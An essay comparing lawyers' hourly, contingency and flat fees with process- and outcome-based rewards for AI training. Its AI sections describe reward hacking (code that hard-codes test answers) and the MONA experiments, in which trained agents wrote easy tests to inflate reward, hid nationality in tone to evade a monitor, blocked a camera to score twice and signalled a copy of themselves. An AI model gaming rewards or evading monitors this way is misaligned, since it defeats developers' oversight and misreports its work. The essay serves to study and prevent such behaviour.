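# What research on lawyers' fees implies for rewarding AI by process or by outcome

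## How lawyers are paid and how AI systems are rewarded

Three kinds of fee agreement are common in the United States: the client pays the lawyer by the hour, pays a share of whatever the lawyer wins, or pays a price agreed before the work starts. Economists and legal scholars have studied for decades how each affects a lawyer's effort, honesty, appetite for risk and willingness to settle. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make a roughly similar choice when they train a system, because they can reward it for the steps it takes or for the result it reaches. Whether findings about lawyers apply to that choice depends first on how closely the two sets of arrangements match.

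### Three fees and a court's formula

Under an hourly fee, the client pays for each hour the lawyer works, whatever the result. Businesses buy most of their legal work this way. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market*, 90% of the money in its billing data still comes from work charged at standard hourly rates. Those rates now average more than $1,000 an hour at the hundred largest firms and about $600 at the others.

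*Time and Money* (Shepherd and Cloud, 1999) shows that until the mid-1960s, lawyers normally charged some kind of fixed price rather than an hourly fee. It traces the change to a 1938 reform that let each side in a federal lawsuit force the other to hand over extensive information before trial. After that, nobody could tell in advance whether a case would take 100 hours or 500, and lawyers grew reluctant to bear the risk of a fixed price. Large clients could bear that risk at lower cost because bad luck would average out over their hundreds of cases, so they agreed to pay by the hour.

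A lawyer on a contingency fee receives a share of the money recovered, often one third, and nothing if the case fails. The typical client is a person with an injury claim. Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues (1985), in *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort*, drew on interviews with 638 lawyers who had worked on cases in twelve state and federal courts. Of the lawyers on contingency fees, 84% represented individuals, compared with 29% of those on hourly fees; the rest represented organisations.

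Contingency lawyers in New York City almost always charge a one-third share. Courts there have long required them to file a statement of what each case brought in and who received it. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, coded a random sample of 100 of these statements and found that most fees were exactly one third of the recovery after expenses. One third is also the legal maximum, and the figure probably owes more to that cap than to bargaining, because an official inquiry before the cap was introduced in 1957 found that 60% of agreements gave the lawyer half. Clients pay nothing up front, which matters to those who have little money. Helland and Klerman (2024), in *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice*, found that people in the city's poorer zip codes make legal claims at a higher rate than people in wealthier ones, partly because they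 suffer more injuries.

A flat fee is a price fixed in advance for a piece of work, however long it takes. Shepherd and Cloud give the example of $10,000 to handle a case, win or lose. Kritzer and colleagues had too few flat fees in their sample to analyse, and they note that such fees are typically used in small, simple cases. Large firms use them too. Maloney (2026), in *These Am Law Firms Lead the Way on AFAs*, reports that the 200 firms in a trade ranking of large US practices drew an average of 16.4% of their revenue from "alternative" arrangements in fiscal 2025. That category also includes capped fees and success bonuses, so it is hard to say how much of the revenue came from flat fees.

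In a class action, a lawyer sues on behalf of many people, most of whom never meet the lawyer or agree to a fee. *Attorneys' Fees in Class Actions* (Eisenberg, Miller and Germano, 2017) explains that a judge has to set the fee because the absent members cannot bargain, every dollar for the lawyer is a dollar less for them, and the defendant does not care how the other side divides the money. One method is the lodestar, which the U.S. Department of Justice describes as the number of hours reasonably expended multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate, meaning the going rate in the community for similar work. In *Perdue v. Kenny A.* (2010), the Supreme Court treated the product as a rough estimate of what a paying client would have owed a lawyer who charged by the hour. Judges can raise it with a multiplier. They can also award a percentage of the recovery, as most did in the 688 settlements examined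 in *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards* (Fitzpatrick, 2010). Eisenberg and colleagues found that many judges compute both figures and use one to check the other.

Under all these arrangements, the lawyer can act against the client's interest without the client seeing it. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The client is a principal, someone who delegates a task, and the lawyer is an agent, who carries it out and usually knows far more about it. Suppose the lawyer proposes to question three more witnesses. An ordinary client cannot tell whether this is worth doing, and the result of the case will not settle the point later, because cases can be won or lost however careful the lawyer is. According to Shepherd and Cloud, moral hazard leads to too much work under an hourly fee and too little under a fixed one.

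Some clients can reduce the hazard by checking their bills. After the 2008 financial crisis, companies hired former big-firm lawyers who knew how those firms put their bills together, and corporate legal departments now go through every line, according to Thomson Reuters. Someone with one injury claim in a lifetime cannot do that. This difference may explain why companies pay by the hour and injury clients pay by result, but risk and cash explain the pattern about as well. A person with a single case has no other cases to offset a bad outcome, and often could not pay by the hour at all.

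### One claim under three fees

Kritzer and colleagues give an example in a footnote. A lawyer can settle a claim for $6,000 after 20 hours of work. Going to trial might double the recovery but would take another 40 hours. With a one-third share, the lawyer would earn $2,000 from the settlement, or $100 an hour. If the trial did double the recovery, the lawyer would earn $4,000 for 60 hours of work, or about $67 an hour.

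The $67 is an average over all 60 hours, but a lawyer with an offer on the table has already worked 20 of them. The decision depends on what the next 40 would earn, which is a further $2,000, or $50 an hour. The same claim could instead be paid at an hourly rate of $100 or for a flat fee of $2,000. All three lawyers would earn the same if they settled, so any difference comes from what happens if the case continues.

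| Fee | Settle after 20 hours: lawyer / client | Go on to 60 hours: lawyer / client | Lawyer's pay for each extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, $100 | $2,000 / $4,000 | $6,000 / $6,000 | $100 |
| Contingency, one third | $2,000 / $4,000 | $4,000 / $8,000 | $50 |
| Flat, $2,000 | $2,000 / $4,000 | $2,000 / $10,000 | $0 |

If the lawyer could earn $75 an hour on other work, 40 more hours on this case would cost $3,000 in lost earnings and add $6,000 to the claim. The extra work is therefore worthwhile, but only the hourly lawyer would do it. The contingency lawyer would give up $3,000 to earn $2,000, a third of the gain, and the flat-fee lawyer would give up $3,000 for no extra pay.

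The shortfall under a contingency fee can be calculated. Extra work is worth doing when *X* > *wh*, where *X* is the money it adds, *h* is the extra hours and *w* is what an hour is worth elsewhere. The lawyer, who receives a share *s* of that money, does the work only when *sX* > *wh*. If the hours are worth $3,000 elsewhere and the lawyer's share is one third, the work is worthwhile once it adds more than $3,000, but the lawyer won't do it unless it adds more than $9,000. When it would add an amount between those figures, the lawyer settles too early. Raising the lawyer's share would narrow the gap but reduce the client's share.

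If the extra 40 hours add only $2,000, so that the claim yields $8,000 in total, the hourly fee is the one that fails. The extra work takes $3,000 worth of the lawyer's time and produces $2,000, so nobody should do it. The contingency lawyer stops because the work would pay about $17 an hour, and the flat-fee lawyer stops too. The hourly lawyer still collects $100 an hour and continues, which leaves the client with $2,000 instead of the $4,000 that a settlement would have given. This is padding, which is work or a record of work that increases the payment but adds nothing to the value of the result, or adds far less than it costs.

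The client's preference is a poor guide to which of these decisions is right. Even in the wasteful version, the contingency client gains about $1,333 if the lawyer carries on, because the client pays nothing for the lawyer's hours. Kritzer and colleagues make this objection to an older benchmark, an imaginary lawyer who does whatever a fully informed client would authorise. If the client pays no more for extra hours, that lawyer would hardly ever stop. A better test compares the gain with the value of the lawyer's time, regardless of who bears that cost.

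The example is simplified. Trials are uncertain, and plaintiffs won only 29% of the New York cases that went to a decision in the records of Helland and colleagues, so the $12,000 makes most sense as an average over wins and losses. The result also depends heavily on valuing the lawyer's hour at $75. A lawyer with little other work might value an hour at $30 and would then go to trial on a one-third share, while an hourly lawyer with a better-paying client waiting might settle. Lawyers also have professional standards and consciences. Kritzer and colleagues doubted that money alone determines lawyers' choices, and they found a clear gap in hours only on modest claims.

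### Rewarding steps and rewarding results

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a task, has it make multiple attempts, and gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The developer only has to specify what earns a high score, not how to do the task.

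Outcome-based supervision rewards only the final result. Process-based supervision rewards steps that a supervisor judges to be good, regardless of the final result. A maths problem illustrates the difference. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6? There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, but 8 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. A model might make three attempts at this problem.

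- Attempt A reasons exactly as above and answers 33.
- Attempt B counts the 25 and the 16 correctly, forgets the overlap, and answers 41.
- Attempt C miscounts the multiples of 6 as 17 and the overlap as 9, and answers 25 + 17 − 9 = 33.

Under outcome-based supervision, A and C get full reward and B gets none. A program can do this scoring by comparing each answer with 33. Such a program is called a verifier, and it checks a final result against a known answer, a software test or the rules of formal proof. Under process-based supervision, A does best, B gets credit for two sound steps out of three, and C loses credit for its two miscounts even though they cancel out.

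Because people are slow to judge every step, developers train a process reward model, which scores each step of another model's work. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared a reward model trained on feedback about every step with one trained on final answers. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem in a standard set of maths questions, and the researchers counted how often the solution each reward model scored highest had the right answer. The model trained on step-by-step feedback selected correct solutions more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The experiment tested only the choice among finished solutions. Training a model against either score for a long time is a harder test, because the model can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. OpenAI also said it did not know how far the result would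 hold outside mathematics.

Code differs because there is often no single right answer to compare it with. Say a developer wants a function that returns the number of days between two dates, and the verifier runs it on four pairs of dates, none of which spans a 29 February. A correct program passes, but so does one that treats every year as 365 days long, and so does one that ignores the calendar and looks up the four expected answers in a list. All three earn the same reward, and if the list is the easiest to find, training will favour it. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the developer measures success instead of doing the task. A fuller set of tests would catch both bad programs, and a supervisor who read the code probably would too. Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, uses programming as an example of trust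 in process. Programmers expect their code to work because they have reasoned about what each line does and how the lines fit together.

Ought describes process-based and outcome-based supervision as the ends of a spectrum. In its example, a developer could train an AI business adviser on decisions that turned out well in hindsight, which is outcome-based, or on decisions that looked good to a careful human supervisor beforehand, which is process-based. In between, the adviser could draw up several options that all look sound in advance and choose among them by predicted returns. Ought expects most systems to fall somewhere in the middle.

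### Which reward resembles which fee

Neither Ought nor OpenAI compares its methods with lawyers' fees. The pairings in the following table are an inference from the definitions.

| Fee | What the payment depends on | Nearest reward for an AI system | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee | Hours worked | Process-based supervision | A supervisor judges each step; an hour counts unjudged |
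| Lodestar | Hours that a court accepts as reasonable | Process-based supervision | The court judges after the case is over and knows the result |
| Contingency fee | Money recovered | Outcome-based supervision, with a score that rises with the value of the result | A verifier may return only pass or fail |
| Flat fee | Delivery of the finished work | Outcome-based supervision by a pass-or-fail check | The lawyer's time has a cost; the model's has none unless the developer adds one |

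The top row is the most likely to mislead. A lawyer on an hourly fee can bill for an hour without anyone deciding that it was well spent, and in the worked example the lawyer earned exactly as much for the 40 wasteful hours as for the useful ones. Process-based supervision rewards only steps that pass inspection, so it is closer to a client who approves every line of the bill, or to a court that strikes out unreasonable hours before multiplying the rest by an hourly rate. A pure equivalent of the hourly fee would reward a model for every step or word it produced, good or bad.

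How closely process-based supervision resembles hourly billing depends on how the developer combines the scores for separate steps into one reward. If the developer adds the scores, a model can earn more by taking more steps. In the maths problem, it could list the 25 multiples of 4 one at a time and collect a point for each correct line. If the reward instead equals the score of the weakest step, listing them separately earns nothing extra, so a developer can use process-based supervision without rewarding padding.

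Outcome-based supervision resembles a contingency fee in some cases and a flat fee in others. A contingency lawyer earns more when the client gains more. A pass-or-fail verifier for the maths problem comes close enough to that, because the right answer is all the developer wanted from the attempt. With the date function, the developer wants a program that will work for years on dates nobody has thought of, but the reward depends on four tests. That is more like a flat fee for a document such as a will, which the client pays for on signing and whose faults may come to light only after the client is dead. The better the tests, the more the reward behaves like a share of the client's gain. Shepherd and Cloud class the contingency fee as a kind of fixed fee, since neither pays directly for additional hours, though they concede that extra work may raise the recovery and the fee with it. In the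 worked example, that increase in the fee accounts for the whole difference between $50 an hour and nothing.

The $75 has no natural counterpart in training. The contingency lawyer settled early because other clients were waiting, but a model rewarded for correct answers has no other clients, and nothing in the reward discourages it from continuing. Developers can discourage it with a length penalty, which deducts from the reward for each token (the unit of text a model produces). Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.0001 points per token. Another 3,000 tokens of checking then reduce the reward by 0.3 points, so they raise the expected reward only if they improve the chance of being right by more than 30 percentage points. Without the penalty, any improvement would favour the longer attempt.

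The developer is also freer than the client to choose these numbers. A client who offers a larger share gives up money, but a developer can double the reward for a correct answer at no cost, because the reward is only a score. The developer still pays for the computing time behind each attempt. In the worked example, the lawyer settled early because a third of the gain had to cover all of the cost. A developer who knows what a right answer and a token are worth can avoid that distortion by setting the reward and the token penalty in proportion to those values.

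## The case for rewarding the work

A developer can set a reward in proportion to the value of a right answer only if someone can recognise one. In much legal work, nobody can tell whether an answer was right until long after the client has paid, if ever. Arguments for rewarding the work rather than the result, in law and in AI, mostly start from this difficulty.

### What an hourly bill is for

Lawyers have predicted the end of the billable hour for decades, and a writer in the American Bar Association's journal attacked it as early as 1963. Choi's *In Defense of the Billable Hour* argues that it has survived because the hourly bill is a monitoring tool.

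An itemised bill shows the client the lawyer's rate and how the firm spent its time. Suppose the client is a company whose in-house lawyer used to work at a large firm and knows what a contract review involves. If she sees 30 hours billed for a review that took 12 last year, she can dispute the charge. Next time she can cap the hours, require the firm to ask before it exceeds a budget, or hire someone else. The last threat matters most because the firm wants the company's future business. Many partners reduce their associates' hours on a bill before sending it because they expect the client to complain.

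Choi's central claim is that a client can correct the excess work that an hourly fee encourages, but not the shortfall under a flat or contingency fee. Excess hours appear on the bill unless the lawyer commits fraud, and even then an expert client can often spot them. The client has no such record of work the lawyer didn't do, so a plaintiff whose flat-fee lawyer settled early may never learn what a trial would have brought. Economists call a service like this a credence good, one whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after paying for it.

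The argument works only for clients who can judge the work they are billed for, and Choi gives an example of what happens to the others. A type of lawsuit brings in $1,500 on average. Half of these suits take $1,000 of a lawyer's time and half take $3,000, and the lawyer can tell which is which. If a client who can't tell pays by the hour, the lawyer will say that every suit is worth bringing, and the client will spend $2,000 on average to recover $1,500. If the same client offers a flat $1,000, lawyers will accept only the cheap suits, and the client will make $500 on each. An expert client can pick out the cheap suits without a flat fee.

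This would explain why different clients pay different kinds of fees. Individuals who need a will or a divorce pay flat fees, and large companies pay by the hour for routine work they buy regularly. The same companies often pay some other way when the work is rare and specialised. Wachtell, a New York firm known for corporate takeovers, typically charges a percentage of the deal, and the trial firm Bartlit Beck refuses to bill by the hour. Both are small firms with very large clients, and Choi points out that such firms would bill by the hour if fees simply put the risk on whoever can best bear it.

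The history of the change to hourly fees is harder to interpret. Choi dates it to the 1970s, when companies built up large legal departments whose lawyers would no longer accept a one-line bill for "Professional Services Rendered". Shepherd and Cloud date it to the 1960s and attribute it to unpredictable litigation costs. Both could be right, since unpredictable costs would make lawyers want hourly fees and expert clients would be able to accept them. Choi's evidence from current practice also comes from only a handful of firms. A firm that every company wants to hire for a takeover can probably set its own terms, whether or not its clients can evaluate its bills. Choi replies that small-town lawyers, who have no such power, avoid hourly fees too. But limited cash and the risk of a large bill give those lawyers' clients reasons to prefer a fixed price.

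Choi's most useful prediction is that hourly billing will spread as clients become more expert, whereas most commentators expected it to shrink. Choi's usage figures come from a 2012 survey. The 90% share for hourly billing that Thomson Reuters reported in 2026 fits the prediction, but it also fits inertia.

### A ban on payment by result

American lawyers may not charge criminal defendants a fee that depends on the result. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.5(d), on which most states base their own rules, forbids such contingent fees, as well as fees that depend on securing a divorce or on the amount of alimony.

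The most persuasive reason to ban contingent fees in criminal cases is that they could give lawyers a reason to oppose plea bargains that are good for their clients. Say a prosecutor offers one year in prison, and a trial would bring a 20% chance of acquittal and an 80% chance of eight years. Most defendants would take the year. But a lawyer paid $50,000 for an acquittal and nothing otherwise would earn an average of $10,000 from a trial and nothing from the plea. Supporters of the ban also make two weaker arguments. They say a stake in acquittal would tempt lawyers to use false evidence, but injury lawyers face the same temptation and may still charge by result. They also say a successful defence produces no money from which to take a share, but a defendant who can pay a flat fee could pay a success fee from the same savings.

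The plea-bargain problem arises because the lawyer is paid for only one good result, while the client cares about a range of them. A pass-or-fail verifier has the same defect wherever partial success is worth having. The ban is stronger evidence against paying for results than for paying by the hour, because defence lawyers may still charge flat fees and often do.

### Tasks with no outcome to reward

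Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the case for process-based supervision in a 2022 essay for Ought. They begin with tasks that have no usable outcome. A developer who wants an AI system to forecast the effects of a vaccine over thirty years cannot wait thirty years to score the forecast. Much of government policy, long-range planning and research on AI safety has the same problem. They argue that AI trained only on outcomes will therefore improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as holding people's attention and persuading them in short conversations.

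For such tasks, Stuhlmüller and Byun would reward the steps. In their example, a person wants to know whether iron supplements would help. The system clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards any that are irrelevant or badly designed, and summarises the rest. A supervisor can check each step the same day, long before anyone knows whether the supplements worked. The method depends on breaking a long task into short ones that make sense separately, and they call this the fundamental problem.

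Their second argument concerns reward hacking. Any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and tampering with the measure may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the task. If nobody rewards the outcome, there is no outcome measure to game. They call this "safety by construction", which seems too strong, because the supervisor's opinion still determines the reward, and a system can learn to make its steps look better than they are.

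Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that there are strong reasons to reward outcomes. Training a whole system on its final score nearly always improves that score, and research on vision and language moved from structured systems to ones trained this way. They were unsure which approach would win, and took that as a reason to develop process-based methods early.

Neither work cites the other, so the resemblance to Choi's argument is an inference. Both recommend rewarding something that can be observed now when quality will become apparent late or never. But Choi says that clients cannot monitor quality, and they need to know only roughly how long a job should take. A supervisor of process has to judge whether each step is good, which is much harder.

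### Two early experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The researchers, at DeepMind, trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. Some versions learned only from whether the final answer was right. Others imitated solutions that people had written, or learned from annotators who marked the first serious mistake in each attempt.

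The two methods produced about equally accurate final answers. In the simplest comparison, the outcome-based version got 23.5% of problems wrong and the process-based version 22.3%. People then checked solutions with correct answers for faulty reasoning. They found at least one bad step in 12.4% of the solutions from the best model trained only on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based model.

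These figures are rough. Each is based on 200 problems, and the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must agree on an error and 22.8% if one is enough. Starting from human solutions also mattered a great deal. A model that imitated those solutions before training on final answers had a 3.7% rate of faulty reasoning when a reward model, also trained on final answers, selected its best attempts.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account of OpenAI's experiment on choosing among finished solutions. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to 500 test problems, and the process reward model trained on these labels chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. On recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for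 the outcome-trained reward model. The two models had learned from different data, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large process model to supply the labels, and process supervision again produced better results.

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying together the probabilities that its steps were correct. This rule penalizes padding, because extra steps lower the score. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of about 0.82, and twenty give about 0.67.

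OpenAI described the result as a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in maths. Human labels turned out to be expensive, however, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute. A program restarts the model from a given step many times and scores the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. This avoids paying people to label steps, but the labels now come from outcomes. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers also have to estimate the worth of a single action from eventual results in tasks where an AI system acts in the world. The same paper argues that a model can game a learned judge of steps much as it can game a learned judge of outcomes, and proposes automatic checks on each step instead. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that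 process reward models typically fail on problems harder than the two sets used in these experiments.

### MONA

Neither experiment tested whether rewarding steps prevents a model from planning a reward hack over several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows that rewarding steps does not prevent this if the rest of the training stays the same.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. Leaving aside any discount for delay, training favours the action at step *i* that maximises

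*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ,

where *r*ᵢ is the reward at that step and *t* is the last step. An early action that corrupts a later measurement therefore earns credit for the inflated score. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps only the first term and adds another:

*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ.

Here *a*ᵢ is the approval of an overseer, who forecasts how much the action will help with the rest of the task without seeing its results. Because the overseer looks ahead, the agent can still learn to carry out long projects even though its training is short-sighted, but only through steps that an overseer thought wise in advance.

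The researchers built three test environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the test cases for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training and MONA used the same reward for each step, but only ordinary training also credited a step with the rewards that came after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough tests and easy tests each score 0.9, and that the code then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. The totals are 1.5 and 1.9, so ordinary training favours easy tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by making its tests easy. Over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinarily trained models earned more reward but wrote worse code, as judged by high-quality tests they had never seen.

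In the second environment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model scored almost perfectly, which is impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor detected almost no mention of it. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. Its rewrite for a Welsh applicant called her finances low-risk, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the rewrite cast doubt on the same figures. The MONA model scored about 70% and did not use nationality.

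The researchers suspect that the ordinary model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one run, they accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone.

The third environment was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the original team's released data. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games, whereas agents trained with MONA blocked it in 0% and did what the designers intended in 99.9%.

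Those MONA agents had a perfect overseer, which no developer will have. Heath replaced it with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of games. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can do so little has few chances to cheat. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most configurations were run only once.

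Whether MONA prevents the hack depends on how the overseer reaches the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hack returned. MONA therefore rules out step labels that developers derive from final answers.

MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it does not maximise total reward. It would also be unlikely to produce anything like "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took that move for a blunder, so an overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They meant it for later systems whose strategies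 people cannot follow.

It also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in a blog post about the paper that their coding agent sometimes wrote a function that listed the expected answer to each test. They argue that such hacks are easier to catch and usually less dangerous, and that developers can make the steps smaller.

### Which parts of the idea matter

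Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined an earlier version of the proposal in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). Shah later confirmed that the two versions were the same idea. Byrnes finds the word "process" misleading because each step the supervisor reads is itself the outcome of thinking the supervisor never sees. A system could think for five hours in ways nobody can follow, propose sending one email, and still count as process-based.

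Byrnes's argument relies on two features of the training. The system has no contact with the outside world while it thinks, and each training signal affects only the thinking that led to the latest proposal. Developers therefore never reward a system for doing something harmful in the world that happened to help. Byrnes lists a modest aim as a third ingredient. The method removes one route to dangerous behaviour, but a system could still acquire bad goals in some other way and act on them later.

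Byrnes also warns against thinking of such a system as an employee who doesn't care about the company. Even a lazy employee knows a performance review is coming in two months, but the trained system would treat each proposal as if the world ended once the boss had judged it. In this respect, MONA differs greatly from the billable hour. Choi's client has power over a law firm because the firm looks ahead to future business, whereas MONA is meant to be safe because training never rewards the agent for looking ahead.

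The main objection to MONA is that the overseer has to understand every step. Byrnes imagines an AI system designing an aircraft that proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the overseer could not tell without knowing most of what the system had learned about the design. The overseer would also have to pick it out from thousands of questions that sound just as sensible, since the system is not rewarded for whether the aircraft flies. Byrnes concludes that checking the steps might amount to redoing the project, and doubts that such a system could achieve much. Byrnes is assuming a particular design for future AI, and allows that the conclusion may not hold for language models.

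Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is easier than making one. The overseer only has to see why a step would help, not know how to finish the project. The agent can explain its reasons, and during training the overseer can spend thousands of hours on research or consult other AI models. In the discussion under the Farquhar, Lindner and Shah post, Shah adds that many mistakes are recoverable. If the task is to book a table and the overseer wrongly approves a click on the restaurant's menu, the agent can go back at the next step. Such mistakes make the agent somewhat inefficient but not useless. For agents that use computers, Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action.

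The reply is convincing for restaurant bookings but less so for aircraft. An overseer who lacks the expertise could leave the forecast to a better-informed expert or a prediction market, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that this creates a new principal-agent problem. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal and bet that the agent would score well, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the hack. Choi's account of law firms suggests a similar limit. Companies can check the hours billed for legal work they buy every month, but in a takeover, which they may face only once, they tend to pay their lawyers some other way.

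## The case for rewarding the result

A person with one injury claim, like a company in its only takeover, is poorly placed to check a lawyer's hours. Under a contingency fee, the client has less need to check them, because the lawyer earns more only when the client recovers more and gets no extra pay for wasted hours.

### What the injury client buys

Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, describe the contingency fee as payment for three services. The lawyer does the legal work, advances the costs of the case, which can reach six figures, and insures the client against losing. A client who recovers nothing owes no fee and usually doesn't have to repay the costs. About 96% of people who sue over injuries in the United States pay this way. Supporters admit that a one-third share only roughly aligns the lawyer's interests with the client's. Judge Frank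 Easterbrook answered that an "imperfect alignment of interests is better than a conflict of interests", and he thought hourly fees could create such a conflict.

The insurance matters most to people with little money. Danzon (1983), in *Contingent fees for personal injury litigation*, gives the example of medical malpractice suits, where the average award in 1976 was about $29,000. Suppose a plaintiff with $20,000 in savings hires a lawyer by the hour and the bill comes to a third of that award, which Danzon treats as an upper limit. The plaintiff would have about $40,000 after winning or about $10,000 after losing. Someone with an average dislike of risk would refuse the gamble unless the chance of winning was at least 66%, but plaintiffs won only 41% of cases. A lawyer who takes on the risk can spread it over many cases.

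The risk also makes contingency fees look too high to anyone who examines only successful cases. Danzon notes that about 60% of malpractice claimants with lawyers recovered something. If lawyers expect those odds and just cover the value of their time on average, their fees in successful cases must be about 67% above the value of the hours they spent.

### Danzon's model of competing lawyers

In the earlier worked example, a lawyer with a one-third share settled for $6,000 even though 40 more hours would have been worthwhile. Economists before Danzon treated this shortfall in hours as built into the contingency fee. Danzon argues that it depends on how lawyers compete for clients.

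Let *p* be the chance of winning, *A* the amount won, *L* the lawyer's hours, *w* the value of an hour and *a* the lawyer's share. A client who paid by the hour and fully understood the case would choose the hours that maximise *pA* − *wL*. The client would buy more hours until the last one added only *w* to the expected award. In the older model, the contingency lawyer maximises *apA* − *wL* and so stops too soon.

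Danzon supposes that lawyers bid for the case by offering the client the largest expected recovery after fees, (1 − *a*)*pA*. Competition pushes their expected fee down to the value of their time, so *apA* = *wL*. The client then expects to keep *pA* − *wL*, which is what the well-informed hourly client would maximise. A client who knows nothing about law can therefore get the right amount of work by accepting the best offer.

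The worked example shows how a client could do better with a lawyer who charges a higher percentage. Each lawyer's time is worth $75 an hour. A lawyer who plans to settle after 20 hours has to cover $1,500, and a 25% share of a $6,000 settlement does that and leaves the client $4,500. A lawyer who plans to go to trial and work 60 hours has to cover $4,500, which takes 37.5% of a $12,000 award and leaves the client $7,500.

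Once hired, however, the second lawyer has a reason to break the promise. The lawyer would earn $2,250 for $1,500 worth of work by settling, but would only break even by going to trial. Danzon recognises that something has to hold lawyers to their bids, and suggests that they keep them to protect their reputations with past clients and with other lawyers who refer cases to them. Nobody had systematic evidence of how common such referrals were, so Danzon presents the result as a limiting case.

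Danzon also gives two reasons to think that the older model exaggerated the shortfall. In that model, the last hour worked by a lawyer on a one-third share added three times its cost to the award. Plaintiffs could therefore have gained by buying legal insurance, even at a steep premium, and paying lawyers by the hour, but such insurance never became popular in the United States. The model also implied that fee percentages would move with lawyers' earnings, but they barely changed from the 1950s to the 1970s. Neither point is decisive, because people who have not been injured may never think of insuring against legal fees, and fee percentages can also stay the same if lawyers don't compete on them.

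### A price that hardly moves

Engstrom and Holland-Stergar take the second view of that stability. The usual fee is still about one third, and a firm whose staff settle routine car-crash claims charges about the same percentage as a lawyer who takes risky malpractice suits. This fits poorly with Danzon's model, in which the percentage depends on how strongly the award responds to extra hours, because that response is unlikely to be the same in both kinds of case.

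Contingency lawyers also seem to keep the savings when their costs fall. Around 1980, courts in Kentucky simplified their procedures, and the average case went from sixteen months to five. Clients who paid by the hour saved about 24%, but contingency clients saved nothing. In litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, five firms together had about 2,000 clients. Roughly half were referred by other lawyers, who took a quarter of the fee. The firms charged the clients who came directly the same 40% as those who were referred, though they had no referral fee to pay.

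Engstrom, Holland-Stergar and their students examined the websites of 500 personal injury law firms in 2024 to find out whether clients could compare prices. They picked ten firms at random from each state, using the directory of the main trade association for plaintiffs' lawyers, and spent four minutes on each site looking for a fee percentage. They counted even a statement of what most lawyers in the state charge. Only 22 sites, or 4.4%, gave a figure, and all but one of the figures were about one third. One firm advertised that it charged less than its competitors. In 1997, only 7 of 1,425 advertisements in telephone directories stated a percentage.

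Engstrom and Holland-Stergar think clients give the fee little attention because it comes out of money they don't yet have and may never receive. Clients also can't easily judge a lawyer's quality. Firms compete through advertising, and some of the money they spend on it could have gone to clients. But these lawyers don't necessarily earn too much, since on average and over time they seem to make little more than lawyers who charge by the hour.

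These findings undermine the assumption of competition in Danzon's model, because a client who cannot compare lawyers' percentage fees is even less likely to be able to compare expected recoveries. They don't affect the arguments about risk and access, since a poor client still benefits from owing a fee only after a win.

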